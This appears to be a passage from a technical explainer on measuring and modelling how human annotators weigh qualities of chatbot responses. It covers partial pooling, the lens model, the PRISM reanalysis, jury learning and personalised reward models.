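adjusted weight = b × own estimate + (1 − b) × group average

b = V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true weights across annotators, and E is the squared standard error of this annotator's estimate. The more uncertain the estimate, the closer b is to zero and the more the average counts.

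Suppose the average weight on caution is 0.4 and true weights have a standard deviation of 0.2, so V is 0.04. Ann has judged 400 pairs and Ben 25, with typical gaps in caution of about one point. Their standard errors are then roughly 0.1 and 0.4. Both have an estimated weight of exactly zero:

| | Pairs judged | Own estimate | b | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 400 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
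| Ben | 25 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The adjustment preserves most of Ann's apparent indifference to caution but removes most of Ben's. This makes sense for predicting Ben's next vote, since 25 noisy votes are weak evidence that he is unusual. But his adjusted weight of 0.32 doesn't show that he cares about caution, because most of that number comes from other people. The developer should therefore keep b next to every adjusted weight.

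Partial pooling also makes annotators look more alike than they are. In its usual form, it assumes that true weights cluster around one average. If half the annotators give caution a weight of 0 and the other half give it 0.8, the method pulls the estimates for both groups towards 0.4, which is nobody's actual weight. *Analyzing Policy Capturing Data Using Structural Equation Modeling for Within-Subject Experiments (SEMWISE)* describes an alternative that accounts for measurement error while relating each person's weights to possible causes or consequences of those weights.

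### Different weights or uneven application

Two annotators can disagree because their weights differ or because they apply similar weights unevenly. The lens model equation separates the two. It takes its name from Egon Brunswik's idea that people judge things they can't observe directly through the cues available to them, as if through a lens. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, give the version for two judges:

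r = G × R₁ × R₂ + C × √(1 − R₁²) × √(1 − R₂²)

The left side, r, is the correlation between the two annotators' ratings. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, define the other terms for a judge and a real outcome, such as tomorrow's weather. With a second annotator in place of the outcome, they are:

- **G** is the correlation between the ratings that the two fitted models predict. It measures how similar the annotators' weights are in their effects.
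- **R₁** and **R₂** are the multiple correlations for the first and second annotator. They measure how closely each annotator follows their own fitted weights.
- **C** is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, the parts of the ratings that the models fail to predict.

If C is zero, only the first term is left. Two quite different pairs of annotators can then agree equally well:

| | G | R₁ and R₂ | r |
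|---|---|---|---|
| Similar weights, applied unevenly | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| Different weights, applied steadily | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

If the unevenness is random, having the first pair judge everything several times and averaging their ratings would bring r close to 0.9. Repeated judging would never raise the second pair's r much above 0.5. Dhami and Olsson call the first kind of case false disagreement, because the annotators agree in principle but their ratings differ. False agreement is also possible, when people with different weights happen to give similar ratings.

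The distinction matters because r can stay the same while its causes change. In early experiments that Dhami and Olsson review, researchers trained people to use different weights and then had them solve problems together. Their weights became more similar, but they applied the new weights less consistently, so they still disagreed nearly as much as before.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers and found an average R of 0.80 for the human judges. If two annotators had that R and identical weights, and C were zero, their judgments would correlate at only 0.64. A developer who concludes from such a correlation that the annotators have different priorities could easily be wrong.

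R also falls when an annotator consistently uses an attribute that the developer left out, or uses a listed one in a way that a weighted sum can't capture. Repeated items help distinguish these cases from inconsistency. If errors on the two occasions are independent, the correlation between an annotator's first and second ratings equals the share of variation that is stable. Suppose R is 0.7, so the weights explain 49% of the variation. If the repeat correlation is 0.5, the weights explain almost all of the stable variation. If it is 0.9, another 41% of the variation is stable but unexplained, and the developer should look for a missing attribute before calling the annotator inconsistent.

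G also depends on the items. Suppose Ann gives usefulness a weight of 0.6 and caution a weight of 0.4, and Ben does the reverse. If the two attributes vary equally and independently across the dataset, G is 0.92. G rises to 0.99 if the attributes have a correlation of +0.8, so that useful responses also tend to be cautious, and falls to 0.47 if the correlation is −0.8. The annotators' weights are the same in all three cases. A developer comparing several pairs of annotators should therefore calculate G for all of them on the same items.

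The equation works best with graded ratings. With A-or-B votes, a linear model can't exactly fit even a perfectly consistent annotator, so R will look too low. The basic version also uses the same attributes for both annotators. Stewart's *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* extends it to judges who use different sets of attributes.

Even a correct split between G and R doesn't determine how to treat the differences between annotators. The book *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes stable differences between judges as a form of noise. Doherty and colleagues object that these differences often reflect people's goals, values and experience, and can be grounds for honest disagreement. In alignment data, how to treat them depends on whether the developer asked annotators to follow a rule or to give their own view.

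### Why fitted weights can mislead

Because only the product of weight and perceived strength affects a verdict, the fitted weights depend on whose attribute ratings the developer uses. Suppose Ben sees twice as much caution as Ann does and gives it half the weight. His fitted weight will be half of Ann's if the developer uses each annotator's own ratings of caution, but the same as hers if the developer uses one shared set. Cao and colleagues fitted their AI judges' weights both ways for this reason.

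Which values to use depends on the purpose. With shared attribute values, differences in how annotators perceive a response show up as differences in their weights. Using each annotator's own ratings instead brings in differences in how people use the rating scale, since an annotator who keeps all their ratings within a narrow range will seem to have larger weights. An anchor that fixes the scale for everyone can help. The best anchors are attributes that people can read off directly, such as word count. For less concrete attributes, a few reference responses with agreed scores work similarly.

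In a logistic regression, the overall size of an annotator's weights also depends on how consistent their judgments are. If Ann's fitted weights are 1.2 and 0.8 and Ben's are 0.6 and 0.4, Ben may just be less consistent. Comparing the ratio between each annotator's weights is safer, and here that ratio is 1.5 for both.

When attributes are correlated, their separate weights are harder to estimate. If accurate responses are nearly always useful too, it is hard to tell from the votes which quality the annotator was rewarding. By the standard formula, a correlation of r between two attributes multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.9 that is about 5.3, so the developer needs about five times as many judgments for the same precision. Different measures of an attribute's importance also tend to disagree when attributes are correlated. *Measuring the importance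 of cues in policy capturing* argues for using the plain regression weight, the expected change in the rating per unit of the attribute, because it should stay the same when the correlations change. That makes the weight easier to interpret, but the developer still needs the extra judgments to estimate it.

An attribute missing from the list can distort the weights on the others. Suppose Ann likes long responses and doesn't care about caution, so her true weights are 0.5 on length and zero on caution. Suppose also that responses with one more point of caution are on average 0.6 points longer. If the developer leaves length out, Ann's fitted weight on caution will be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If her true weight on length were −0.5, her fitted weight on caution would be −0.3, and she would appear to object to caution.

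Such an omission sometimes shows up in the residuals. If Ann and Ben both like length, their residuals will tend to rise and fall together, making C positive. If one likes length and the other dislikes it, C will be negative. But if only Ann cares about length, C can be zero even though her estimated weights are wrong. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave judges the value of each attribute, and 0.13 when judges had to find the attributes for themselves. They took the higher figure as a sign that judges were using information the researchers had left out. Annotators reading chatbot responses also have to find the attributes for themselves.

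Finally, an annotator may not be adding up separate considerations. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that if a judgment process is non-additive, it may be impossible to say how important a single attribute is. For example, an annotator who rejects any response with a dangerous error, and otherwise chooses the clearer response, has no fixed trade-off between safety and clarity. The regression will still estimate one, but the estimate will depend on how many dangerous errors the dataset contains.

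### Seven readers of short stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, a study from November 2026, shows how hard it can be to attribute disagreement to differences in how annotators weigh considerations. Seven students of English or psychology each compared the same 60 pairs of AI-written stories. For every pair, they chose the better story on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional force and narrative complexity, and then overall. The researchers fitted a separate logistic regression for each reader to predict the reader's overall choices from their five other answers.

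Two readers preferred the same story only 51.9% of the time. Some evidence supports the researchers' view that readers disagreed because they weighed the stories' qualities differently. For six of the seven readers, judgments on at least one quality matched their overall choices well, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.83, which random clicking would not produce. The written comments also suggest different priorities. On one pair, a reader preferred the first story because it was straightforward about the stages of life, while another chose the second for its deeper characterization.

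But the readers also disagreed about which story had more of each quality. Two readers chose the same story as more authentic 52.5% of the time and as more narratively complex 52.1% of the time. Even on empathy, where they agreed most, they chose the same story only 59.2% of the time. Readers with identical weights could therefore still have made different overall choices. The AI judges of Cao and colleagues mostly agreed on the qualities, so different weights were a more natural explanation for their disagreements.

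Some of the fitted weights may also reflect how much readers liked a story overall, if those who enjoyed it gave it credit for every quality. One check would be to refit each reader's weights using the majority's answers instead of their own, but the majority's answers tell us little when agreement is this close to chance. The data also can't show how consistent the readers were, because nobody read the same story twice.

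The three pairs in which all seven readers chose the same story overall are easier to interpret. In each pair, only three readers thought the winner was more complex, so the other four must have let something else outweigh complexity.

### What 1,396 people rewarded in chatbot responses

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test in October 2026 by reanalysing the PRISM dataset. The 1,396 participants had first rated how important it was to them that AI responses had various attributes, such as being factual, safe or creative. Each participant then held about six conversations. In the first turn of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every response from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated responses from 21 models.

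Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each text and estimated how many rating points each was worth among responses to the same prompt. Length mattered most, although the survey didn't ask about it. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. Relevance to the prompt was worth 3.69 points, and lists and headings were worth 1.93. Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" lowered the score by 2.14 points. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference (0.05 points).

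The zero weight on cautious phrases is very weak evidence about how much these participants cared about safety. The count of those phrases was also unrelated to how safe participants said a response was, and a reply can be safe without telling anyone to consult a professional.

The researchers then tested whether people who called an attribute important also rewarded it more. They compared seven attributes, each measured in three ways. The last column gives the average number of extra rating points an attribute earned when its stated importance, relative to the participant's other priorities, was one standard deviation higher.

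| Measure of the attribute | Example for safety | Extra points |
|---|---|---|
| One text feature chosen to match it | Number of cautious phrases | 0.00 |
| A mix of all twelve features, fitted to people's perceptions | Whichever features went with perceived safety | 0.33 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response | How safe they had found that model's answers | 0.85 |

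With the last measure, people who said an attribute mattered to them gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it. Pairing each priority with the wrong attribute removed the effect (−0.06), so people weren't simply rewarding generally good models. With the first measure, stated priorities seem unrelated to ratings, so using it alone could lead to the mistaken conclusion that people don't know what they want.

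The last measure is still fairly crude. It gives every response from one model the same score, so it can't reflect that a particular answer was unsafe. It also averages over many people, which makes it more reliable than a phrase count for reasons unrelated to perception. Participants had described only the responses they liked best. The difference between 0.85 and 0.00 persisted under resampling, but its 95% interval was wide, from 0.16 to 1.12.

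People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and people who had asked for more detail gave it more. In PRISM, the relative importance people gave to priorities such as "factual" or "helpful" did not predict this weight. A developer who wants to know how annotators weigh length can therefore learn something by asking about length directly.

### Real differences, poor individual estimates

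People also differed in how much they rewarded length. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, all else being equal.

But when Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into random halves and estimated the weights in each, the correlation between halves averaged only 0.021 across the twelve features and was 0.018 for length. In simulated data with the same structure, the correlation for length was only 0.044 when people truly differed as much as the main analysis suggested, and 0.001 when there were no lasting differences.

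The low correlation is therefore expected both if annotators do not differ and if they do but each supplies too little data, so the evidence for differences has to come from the statistical model fitted to all annotators at once. That evidence is strong if the model's assumptions hold. A second method with weaker assumptions was too imprecise to rule out there being no differences.

Weights this uncertain can't improve predictions much. The researchers predicted which of two responses a person would rate higher in a conversation the model had not seen. A baseline that gave everyone the same weights, estimated from the whole group, was right 65.8% of the time.

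| Change to the baseline | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add stated importance, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Add personal weights, partially pooled | −0.02 |
| Add the person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add the person's earlier or later comments on length and formatting | +0.13 |
| Use a better pooled model with no personal information | +1.11 |

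Personal information added 0.13 points at most, while a more flexible model of the average person added 1.11. A developer should make the pooled model as good as possible before crediting any gain to individual differences, because a personal model may just be making up for a poor average. Personal weights helped predict how high the ratings were, but not how the responses ranked. This could matter for safety labels, where a response has to pass a threshold.

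Individual differences may still matter. Accuracy is an average over all pairs, including the many on which most people agree, and a small minority could have strong and unusual preferences without changing it much. Methods that learn a numerical profile of each annotator face the same shortage of judgments per person.

### How many judgments a reliable weight needs

The Spearman–Brown formula, used earlier for averaging several annotators, also works for adding conversations from one person. Participants had a median of six conversations, so half of one person's data is about three. Starting from the simulated reliability of 0.044, the developer can solve for the number of conversations that would bring it to 0.8:

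conversations = 3 × [0.8 × (1 − 0.044)] / [0.044 × (1 − 0.8)] ≈ 3 × 87 ≈ 260

At 3.7 responses per conversation, that is more than 950 ratings from one person to estimate one weight. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 would still take about 65 conversations.

The estimate assumes that a person's weight on length stays constant, that later conversations are as informative as the first few, and that the simulation used the right amount of variation between people. The last assumption matters most. When Chen and colleagues doubled the standard deviation between people, the simulated reliability rose to 0.133, which would lower the requirement to about 78 conversations. Starting from the observed figure of 0.018 would be no better, because with roughly 1,300 people, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.03 in either direction.

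By a rough calculation, nearly all of the 260 is due to noise within conversations, where a person rates up to four responses that differ in many ways besides length. The weight on length also varied between one person's conversations, about as much as it varied between people, perhaps because people want long answers to some questions and short ones to others. If that variation were the only obstacle, four conversations would be enough for a reliability of 0.8. A developer who controls the other differences between responses should therefore need far fewer judgments.

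### Designing more informative comparisons

A conjoint experiment provides this control. The researcher builds the options, setting each attribute independently of the others, and asks people to rate them or choose between them. Because the attributes are no longer correlated, the regression can estimate the effect of each one separately.

Doherty and colleagues describe an early example from Dow Chemical, where three negotiators from each side agreed to re-enact their talks after a bitter three-month strike in 1971. They identified four issues, including the wage rise and the number of strikers to be recalled. With five levels of each issue, there were 625 possible contracts, and each negotiator rated a random 25 of them. The weights fitted to these ratings did not closely match the negotiators' stated priorities. After years of bargaining, the negotiators were also confident that they understood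 the other side's priorities, but they were mistaken.

A contract states its wage rise as a number, so everyone perceives the same amount, but annotators can differ on how cautious a chatbot response is. A developer could remove most of these differences in perception by describing responses in a table ("usefulness 4, caution 2"), but this would measure how people weigh descriptions rather than full responses. Full responses are closer to the real task, but a separate group has to check them, as with the caution probes.

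With three attributes at two levels each, there are eight versions of a response and 28 possible pairs. Twelve pairs differ in only one attribute and show whether it affects the annotator's choice. In seven more, one response is better on two or three attributes and worse on none, so almost everyone will choose it. Only the remaining nine involve a trade-off, so they show how an annotator weighs the attributes against each other.

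The developer can also vary the size of a trade-off to find where an annotator switches from one response to the other. Suppose A is always two points more useful, and B is more cautious by one, two, three or four points. If Ann gives usefulness a weight of 0.6 and caution a weight of 0.4, she is indifferent when B is three points more cautious. Ben, who has the reverse weights, is indifferent at 1.33 points. The switching point gives the ratio of the weights directly, as long as the two annotators perceive the gaps in the same way.

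Larger gaps help here, as they did in the probes. In the partial-pooling example, Ann needed 400 pairs with typical gaps of one point to reduce her standard error to 0.1. With gaps of two points, she would need about 100, provided her choices remained uncertain. Repeating some pairs, as the salary study did with 25 of its 175 profiles, also makes it possible to measure consistency separately from R.

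Some designed pairs combine features that seldom occur together in practice. An annotator may respond oddly, for example, to an answer that is both very detailed and very evasive. Brunswik wanted researchers to study judgment under conditions that represent the real environment, and Kaufmann and colleagues complain that many studies using this method ignore that advice. The developer should therefore test the fitted weights on ordinary pairs that were not used in the design. If the weights predict the annotator's votes on those pairs badly, they may describe only how the annotator handles artificial examples.

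Annotators can also help check the fitted weights. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 40 accounting students each evaluated 160 invented job offers with 19 attributes. Eleven returned later and looked through the fitted weights of all 40, and seven picked out their own. People who can't describe their priorities accurately may still recognize them. If Ann can't tell her fitted weights from Ben's, the developer has reason to doubt that the difference is real.

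## Modelling individual annotators and composing juries

Fitting weights requires a list of attributes and a rating for each, but many datasets contain only verdicts and a record of who gave them. A developer can still use these to train an annotator model, which predicts how a particular person would judge a new response, but not why. The developer can then compare Ann and Ben on a response that only Ann has judged, or estimate what the verdict would have been if different people had judged the response.

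### One output for each annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) presents an early design. It starts with BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and adds a small output layer, or "head", for each annotator. Each head uses those numbers to predict one annotator's label. During training, an annotator's labels adjust their own head and the shared BERT model, but not the other heads. Everyone's labels therefore help train BERT to represent texts, while each head learns one person's labelling habits.

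The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not. They compared the majority vote of the multi-head model's 18 predicted labels with the output of an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels. On F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed hate speech and false alarms, the multi-head model reached 59.5 and the ordinary classifier 57.3. Separate models for each annotator reached only 53.5 and took seven times as long to train as the multi-head model.

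The predicted votes also help find contentious posts. If a share p of the heads predict "hate speech", the variance of the votes is p × (1 − p), which is highest (0.25) when the heads split evenly. This variance tracked the annotators' actual disagreement better than standard measures of a single classifier's confidence. It averaged 0.049 when the predicted majority was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a developer could send high-variance items to people.

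But a head can't learn much from a few labels. In a second dataset, which covered emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators had given fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and some had never marked a particular emotion as present. The multi-head model did worse than the ordinary one on four of six emotions. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the multi-head model did better on four of six, though the ranges of scores still overlapped.

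### How a jury reaches its verdict

Large projects often have thousands of annotators with a few dozen labels each. Later models therefore replace the separate heads with annotator embeddings, which are short lists of numbers learned for each person. One shared network takes the text and a person's embedding and predicts that person's label. Because people who label alike get similar embeddings, the model can use what it learns from one person's labels to predict another's.

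Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used embeddings to let a developer choose whose judgments count. Their data consisted of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. That is about 31 ratings per person. The annotators had also reported their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. The method works as follows:

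1. The model turns the comment into a text embedding. It also looks up an embedding for the annotator and embeddings for the groups the annotator belongs to.
2. All of these enter a recommender network, similar to those that predict how a viewer will like a film. The network predicts this annotator's rating of the comment.
3. The developer specifies who should fill the seats on a jury, for example six women and six men.
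4. The software draws annotators at random to fill the seats, predicts each one's rating and averages the twelve predictions. If the task uses labels instead of ratings, it takes a majority vote.
5. It repeats the draw to form 100 juries and takes the median of their results.

The median protects against an unusual draw or a few badly predicted jurors, but not against errors that affect most jurors. The spread between juries shows whether the verdict depends partly on which members of each group were drawn, as it does when 85 juries call a comment toxic and 15 don't.

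On 5,000 new comments, Gordon and colleagues' model missed each annotator's actual rating by an average of 0.61 points. An ordinary classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone, missed by 0.90. When the model had the annotators' groups but not their identities, it missed by 0.81, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from knowing the individual.

It is less clear what the model learned about each individual. Gordon and colleagues mention that a classifier with one added constant per annotator predicts individuals' ratings far better than a standard classifier does. Such a constant captures how harshly a person rates overall, but not which comments they object to. Before concluding that annotators respond to different things, a developer should check that embeddings predict better than these constants.

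### Changing the seats

Suppose the model predicts that 80% of one group and 30% of another would call a comment toxic. For a jury with six members from each group, the expected share of toxic votes is (6 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.3)/12 = 55%. With three from the first group and nine from the second, it is (3 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.3)/12 = 42.5%, which reverses the expected majority. The table also shows how often randomly drawn juries would reach each majority, with the remaining juries tied.

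| Seats (first group, second group) | Expected toxic votes | Toxic majority | Non-toxic majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | 55.0% | 53% | 23% |
| 5, 7 | 50.8% | 39% | 35% |
| 4, 8 | 46.7% | 27% | 48% |
| 3, 9 | 42.5% | 18% | 61% |

Starting from six and six, moving two seats is enough to reverse the expected majority. Gordon and colleagues call the jury that results from the smallest such change a counterfactual jury. Their software searches for the new allocation that minimises

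sum over groups of (old number of seats − new number of seats)²

while keeping twelve jurors and pushing the average prediction across the threshold for toxicity. In the example, the minimum is 2² + 2² = 8.

If a counterfactual jury differs from the original by one or two seats, the verdict is sensitive to who serves. Sometimes no allocation of seats would change the verdict. If the second group's figure were 60% instead of 30%, every allocation would have an expected toxic majority, so there would be no point in debating the seats for this comment.

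### The moderators' juries

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse the juries of 16. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data would imply, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. The model predicted the ratings of the people eligible for these seats with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for the ordinary classifier.

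On average, a moderator's jury reversed the ordinary classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments. Two annotators disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for comments whose classification stayed the same.

The researchers compared juries from one model with the output of another, so differences between the models, rather than the change of seats, may explain some of the 14% of decisions that were reversed. To isolate the effect of the seats, a developer should run the same annotator model twice, once with the chosen jury and once with a jury that mirrors the original annotators.

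### Newer annotator models

Recent models give demographic groups a more explicit role. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a network containing several smaller "expert" networks. For each text and annotator, the model selects two or three experts, based partly on the annotator's demographics. It beat its competitors for every demographic group on the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues had used. On chatbot safety data, where demographics predicted little, a fine-tuned Llama model did best.

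Xu and colleagues also rebuilt jury learning. It was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the toxicity data, even though Gordon and colleagues had developed it on that data. The rebuilt version used a different text encoder, so the result may not reflect the original system, but it is still a good reason to test several models on one's own data.

Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Disagrees*, present DiADEM, which learns how much importance to give each demographic characteristic. They train it to predict both individual annotators' labels and how much annotators disagree about each item. On the DICES chatbot conversations, its predictions of disagreement correlated at 0.75 with actual disagreement. Prompted language models failed to recover the pattern of disagreement, even when they reasoned step by step.

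A correlation of 0.75 is useful for finding contentious conversations, but a model could achieve it without correctly predicting which people would object. Race and age had more influence in DiADEM than the other characteristics on both datasets, but that doesn't mean they explain most of the disagreement.

### Reward models with personal coefficients

Researchers have applied the same idea to the reward models that steer training. Instead of one reward for everyone, the model learns a set of features shared by all annotators and a coefficient on each feature for each person:

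reward for this person = (coefficient 1 × feature 1) + (coefficient 2 × feature 2) + …

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), annotators only have to rank pairs of responses, not explain their criteria. *LoRe* (2025) describes a similar model that keeps the shared features fixed for a new user and learns that user's coefficients from a few examples.

The formula has the same form as the weighted sum in the three-source model, but its features and coefficients can't safely be read as attributes and weights, because a model with different features can make exactly the same predictions. Suppose Ann's coefficients on features f and g are 1 and 0. If the model had instead learned the features f + g and f − g, coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 would give her the same rewards, because 0.5(f + g) + 0.5(f − g) = f. Ann seems to ignore one feature in the first version and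 to use both equally in the second. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, therefore interpret only each person's total reward function, which is the same in both versions.

They also split each person's coefficients into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation. On Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences between AI responses, they studied 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared part raised accuracy to 67%, from 64% with an existing reward model. Removing every personal deviation changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The deviations didn't help even among people with at least 200 comparisons, and they didn't reliably improve accuracy on PRISM either.

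The method can detect strong personal differences when they exist. Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users with conflicting tastes, and found that personal reward functions predicted 91% of their choices, compared with 52% for a single shared function. When they planted opposite preferences in the numerical representations of real PRISM responses, the personal functions predicted 88% and the shared one 57%. Real people's differences may be weaker, or may involve qualities that the representations don't capture well.

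The contrast with toxicity ratings may arise because a model can predict ratings better by learning how generously each person rates, but that generosity cancels out when the person chooses between two responses. Modelling individual annotators may therefore improve predictions more for safety labels than for paired comparisons.

Very good results are also suspect. While testing *LoRe*, Eldagla and colleagues found that its released software wrote the preferred response as ordinary text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. Accuracy was about 98% with this error, which is higher than the rate at which people repeat their own choices, and 59% without it.

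### Demographics, values and past judgments

Demographics can appear more informative than they are. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on five tasks, including politeness and chatbot safety, with labels from 2,614 annotators. Giving the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for people already in the training data. Giving it each annotator's ID number instead improved them much more, and combining the two was no better than using the ID alone.

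Neither helped for new annotators. The demographics had mostly improved predictions for people with a unique combination of characteristics, so the combination in effect identified the individual. A developer who wants to know whether a group shares a way of judging therefore needs to test on new people as well as new texts.

Demographics sometimes help a little even then. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, divided a hate speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 ways, with different comments and annotators in each. Demographics were most likely to help when annotators mostly agreed in the training set but disagreed in the test set. They also helped more when the training set was larger and when the combinations of characteristics in the test set had also appeared in training.

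In one favourable case, demographics raised AUC, a measure on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, from 64.7 to 66.0. When the researchers shuffled the demographics among annotators, AUC was 64.5. In an unfavourable case, real demographics made no difference. Any developer can easily repeat the shuffle test. If a model does equally well with shuffled demographics, it hasn't learned anything from the real ones.

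Country and culture also predict some disagreement. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight datasets using a map that groups countries into cultural zones by their answers to the World Values Survey. In six of the eight, adding an annotator's zone improved a statistical model that already included demographics. But the zones reduced the unexplained variation between annotators by only about 5% on average, so most of that variation remained among annotators in the same zone.

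A small average effect can still matter for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that people in exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. These made up about 10% of items in most of the datasets. All five raters in one quadrant objected to a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church, while none of the eight in another did.

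The researchers acknowledge that the 10% is a rough estimate. Some quadrants had only a handful of raters, and their formula can flag an item when two of three raters in one quadrant object to it and none of three in another do. With a stricter threshold, the share falls to about 3%. A developer can use the method to choose items for more annotation, but a flag doesn't prove a cultural difference.

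A person's past judgments usually predict their other judgments better than demographics do. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a description of the values that might explain them. A second model then used this "value profile" to predict the person's other ratings. On four large datasets, the past ratings were the best predictor, and the profiles kept more than 70% of their useful information. Demographics helped little, except in a political survey where party affiliation was very informative.

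Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups by these profiles. The groups predicted ratings better than the best demographic split into a similar number of groups. On DICES, just two groups kept 60% of the useful information from individual ratings. But the model inferred people's values from their ratings, so the result doesn't show that the values caused the ratings. A description such as "concerned about harm" may partly restate that someone marks many responses as unsafe.

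Saakyan and colleagues cite separate research in which moral values predicted safety labels better than demographics. Asking about relevant experience may also help. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) found that questions about people's online experiences reduced the need for demographics when predicting their opinions.

### What a jury can diagnose

An annotator model can show which people are likely to disagree about a response. A jury can also show whether the verdict depends on how many seats each group gets. If changing the seats reverses the verdict, the groups tend to favour different verdicts. If juries with the same division of seats keep reaching different verdicts, much of the disagreement is within the groups.

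Neither result identifies the source of the disagreement. Ann's embedding captures anything that helps predict her votes, including what she counts, what she perceives and how she weighs it. The interpretable rules of Oesterling and colleagues at least use named concepts, but they also can't separate what an annotator perceives from how she weighs it.

A developer could try to separate the sources of disagreement by predicting each juror's attribute ratings as well as their verdict, though this method is proposed, not established. The developer would collect ratings of usefulness and caution from many annotators and train the model to predict how useful and how cautious a given juror would find a new response. The developer would then estimate how much weight each juror gives each quality by relating these ratings to the juror's verdicts.

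The model could then swap one part of a juror's judgment at a time, much as Cao and colleagues did with AI judges. Using the earlier example of Ann and Ben, the table shows Ben's score for A over B after each swap:

| Where they differ | Ben's own score | With Ann's perceptions | With Ann's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived strength | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weights | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

If Ben's vote changes only when he gets Ann's perceptions, the two see the response differently. If it changes only when he gets her weights, they either weigh the qualities differently or count different qualities, and the developer would need probes to tell which. The developer could also run the swap on a whole jury, for instance by giving every juror the average perceptions and checking whether the groups still disagree.

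The main danger is that predictions for people with little data tend towards the average, as in partial pooling. The model may then fail to capture how Ben perceives caution, and wrongly explain his unusual votes by his weights. The developer should compare predicted and actual attribute ratings on new responses, and trust the swaps only if the predictions reproduce real differences between jurors.

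### Stereotypes, small groups and the choice of seats

Critics of demographic modelling worry about stereotyping. Reserving a seat for a conservative woman can suggest that any conservative woman would do. Gordon and colleagues reply that they predict individual judgments, not a single group opinion, and show how each juror compares with the rest of their group. Drawing many juries also reveals disagreement within groups. This defends the predictions well, but developers still assign seats by demographic group. Reserving seats for people with similar past judgments would reduce that reliance on demographics, though a developer would then have to explain what those people have in common.

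A dataset may contain too few people from a group to fill the requested jury seats or to predict that group's labels well. The toxicity data had only 54 conservative Hispanic men in the test set, and some moderators asked for more jurors with a particular combination of characteristics than the whole dataset contained. When a model has few labels from a group, it relies more on other people's labels, so a juror meant to add a different view may get a prediction close to the majority's. Gordon and colleagues block seats that the data can't fill and recommend checking errors separately for each group. Their model's errors were similar for Black and Asian annotators (0.65 and 0.62), while the ordinary classifier's were 1.12 and 0.83. But these groups had 1,774 and 817 members in the test set, so the result is less reassuring for much smaller groups.

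Filling the gaps with AI-generated opinions is risky. Xu and colleagues had language models rate texts in the role of people with given demographics. The extra ratings helped on offensiveness and chatbot safety but not on doctor-patient conversations. They warn that such ratings can produce stereotypes and should never replace real people's judgments. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models couldn't reliably predict the safety judgments of different cultural quadrants. On the only dataset they tested that covered all four quadrants, the models did not consistently beat always answering "unsafe".

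Whoever chooses a jury's composition can also choose the outcome, as the example with two groups showed. Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and that a company might use a jury to avoid responsibility. They reply that ordinary training data already implies a jury, which in their case was 74% White, and that nobody deliberately chose it. A company can publish an explicit jury and let the people it affects challenge its composition, but the company remains responsible for the decisions.

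Publishing a jury's composition doesn't settle who should be on it. Of the 16 moderators, 13 said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and 10 gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. These aims can conflict. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) argue in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* that a targeted group sometimes deserves priority because its members understand the harm better or have more at stake. Gordon and colleagues allow for this by letting the jury's composition change with the topic, for example by giving women more seats when a comment may be misogynistic.

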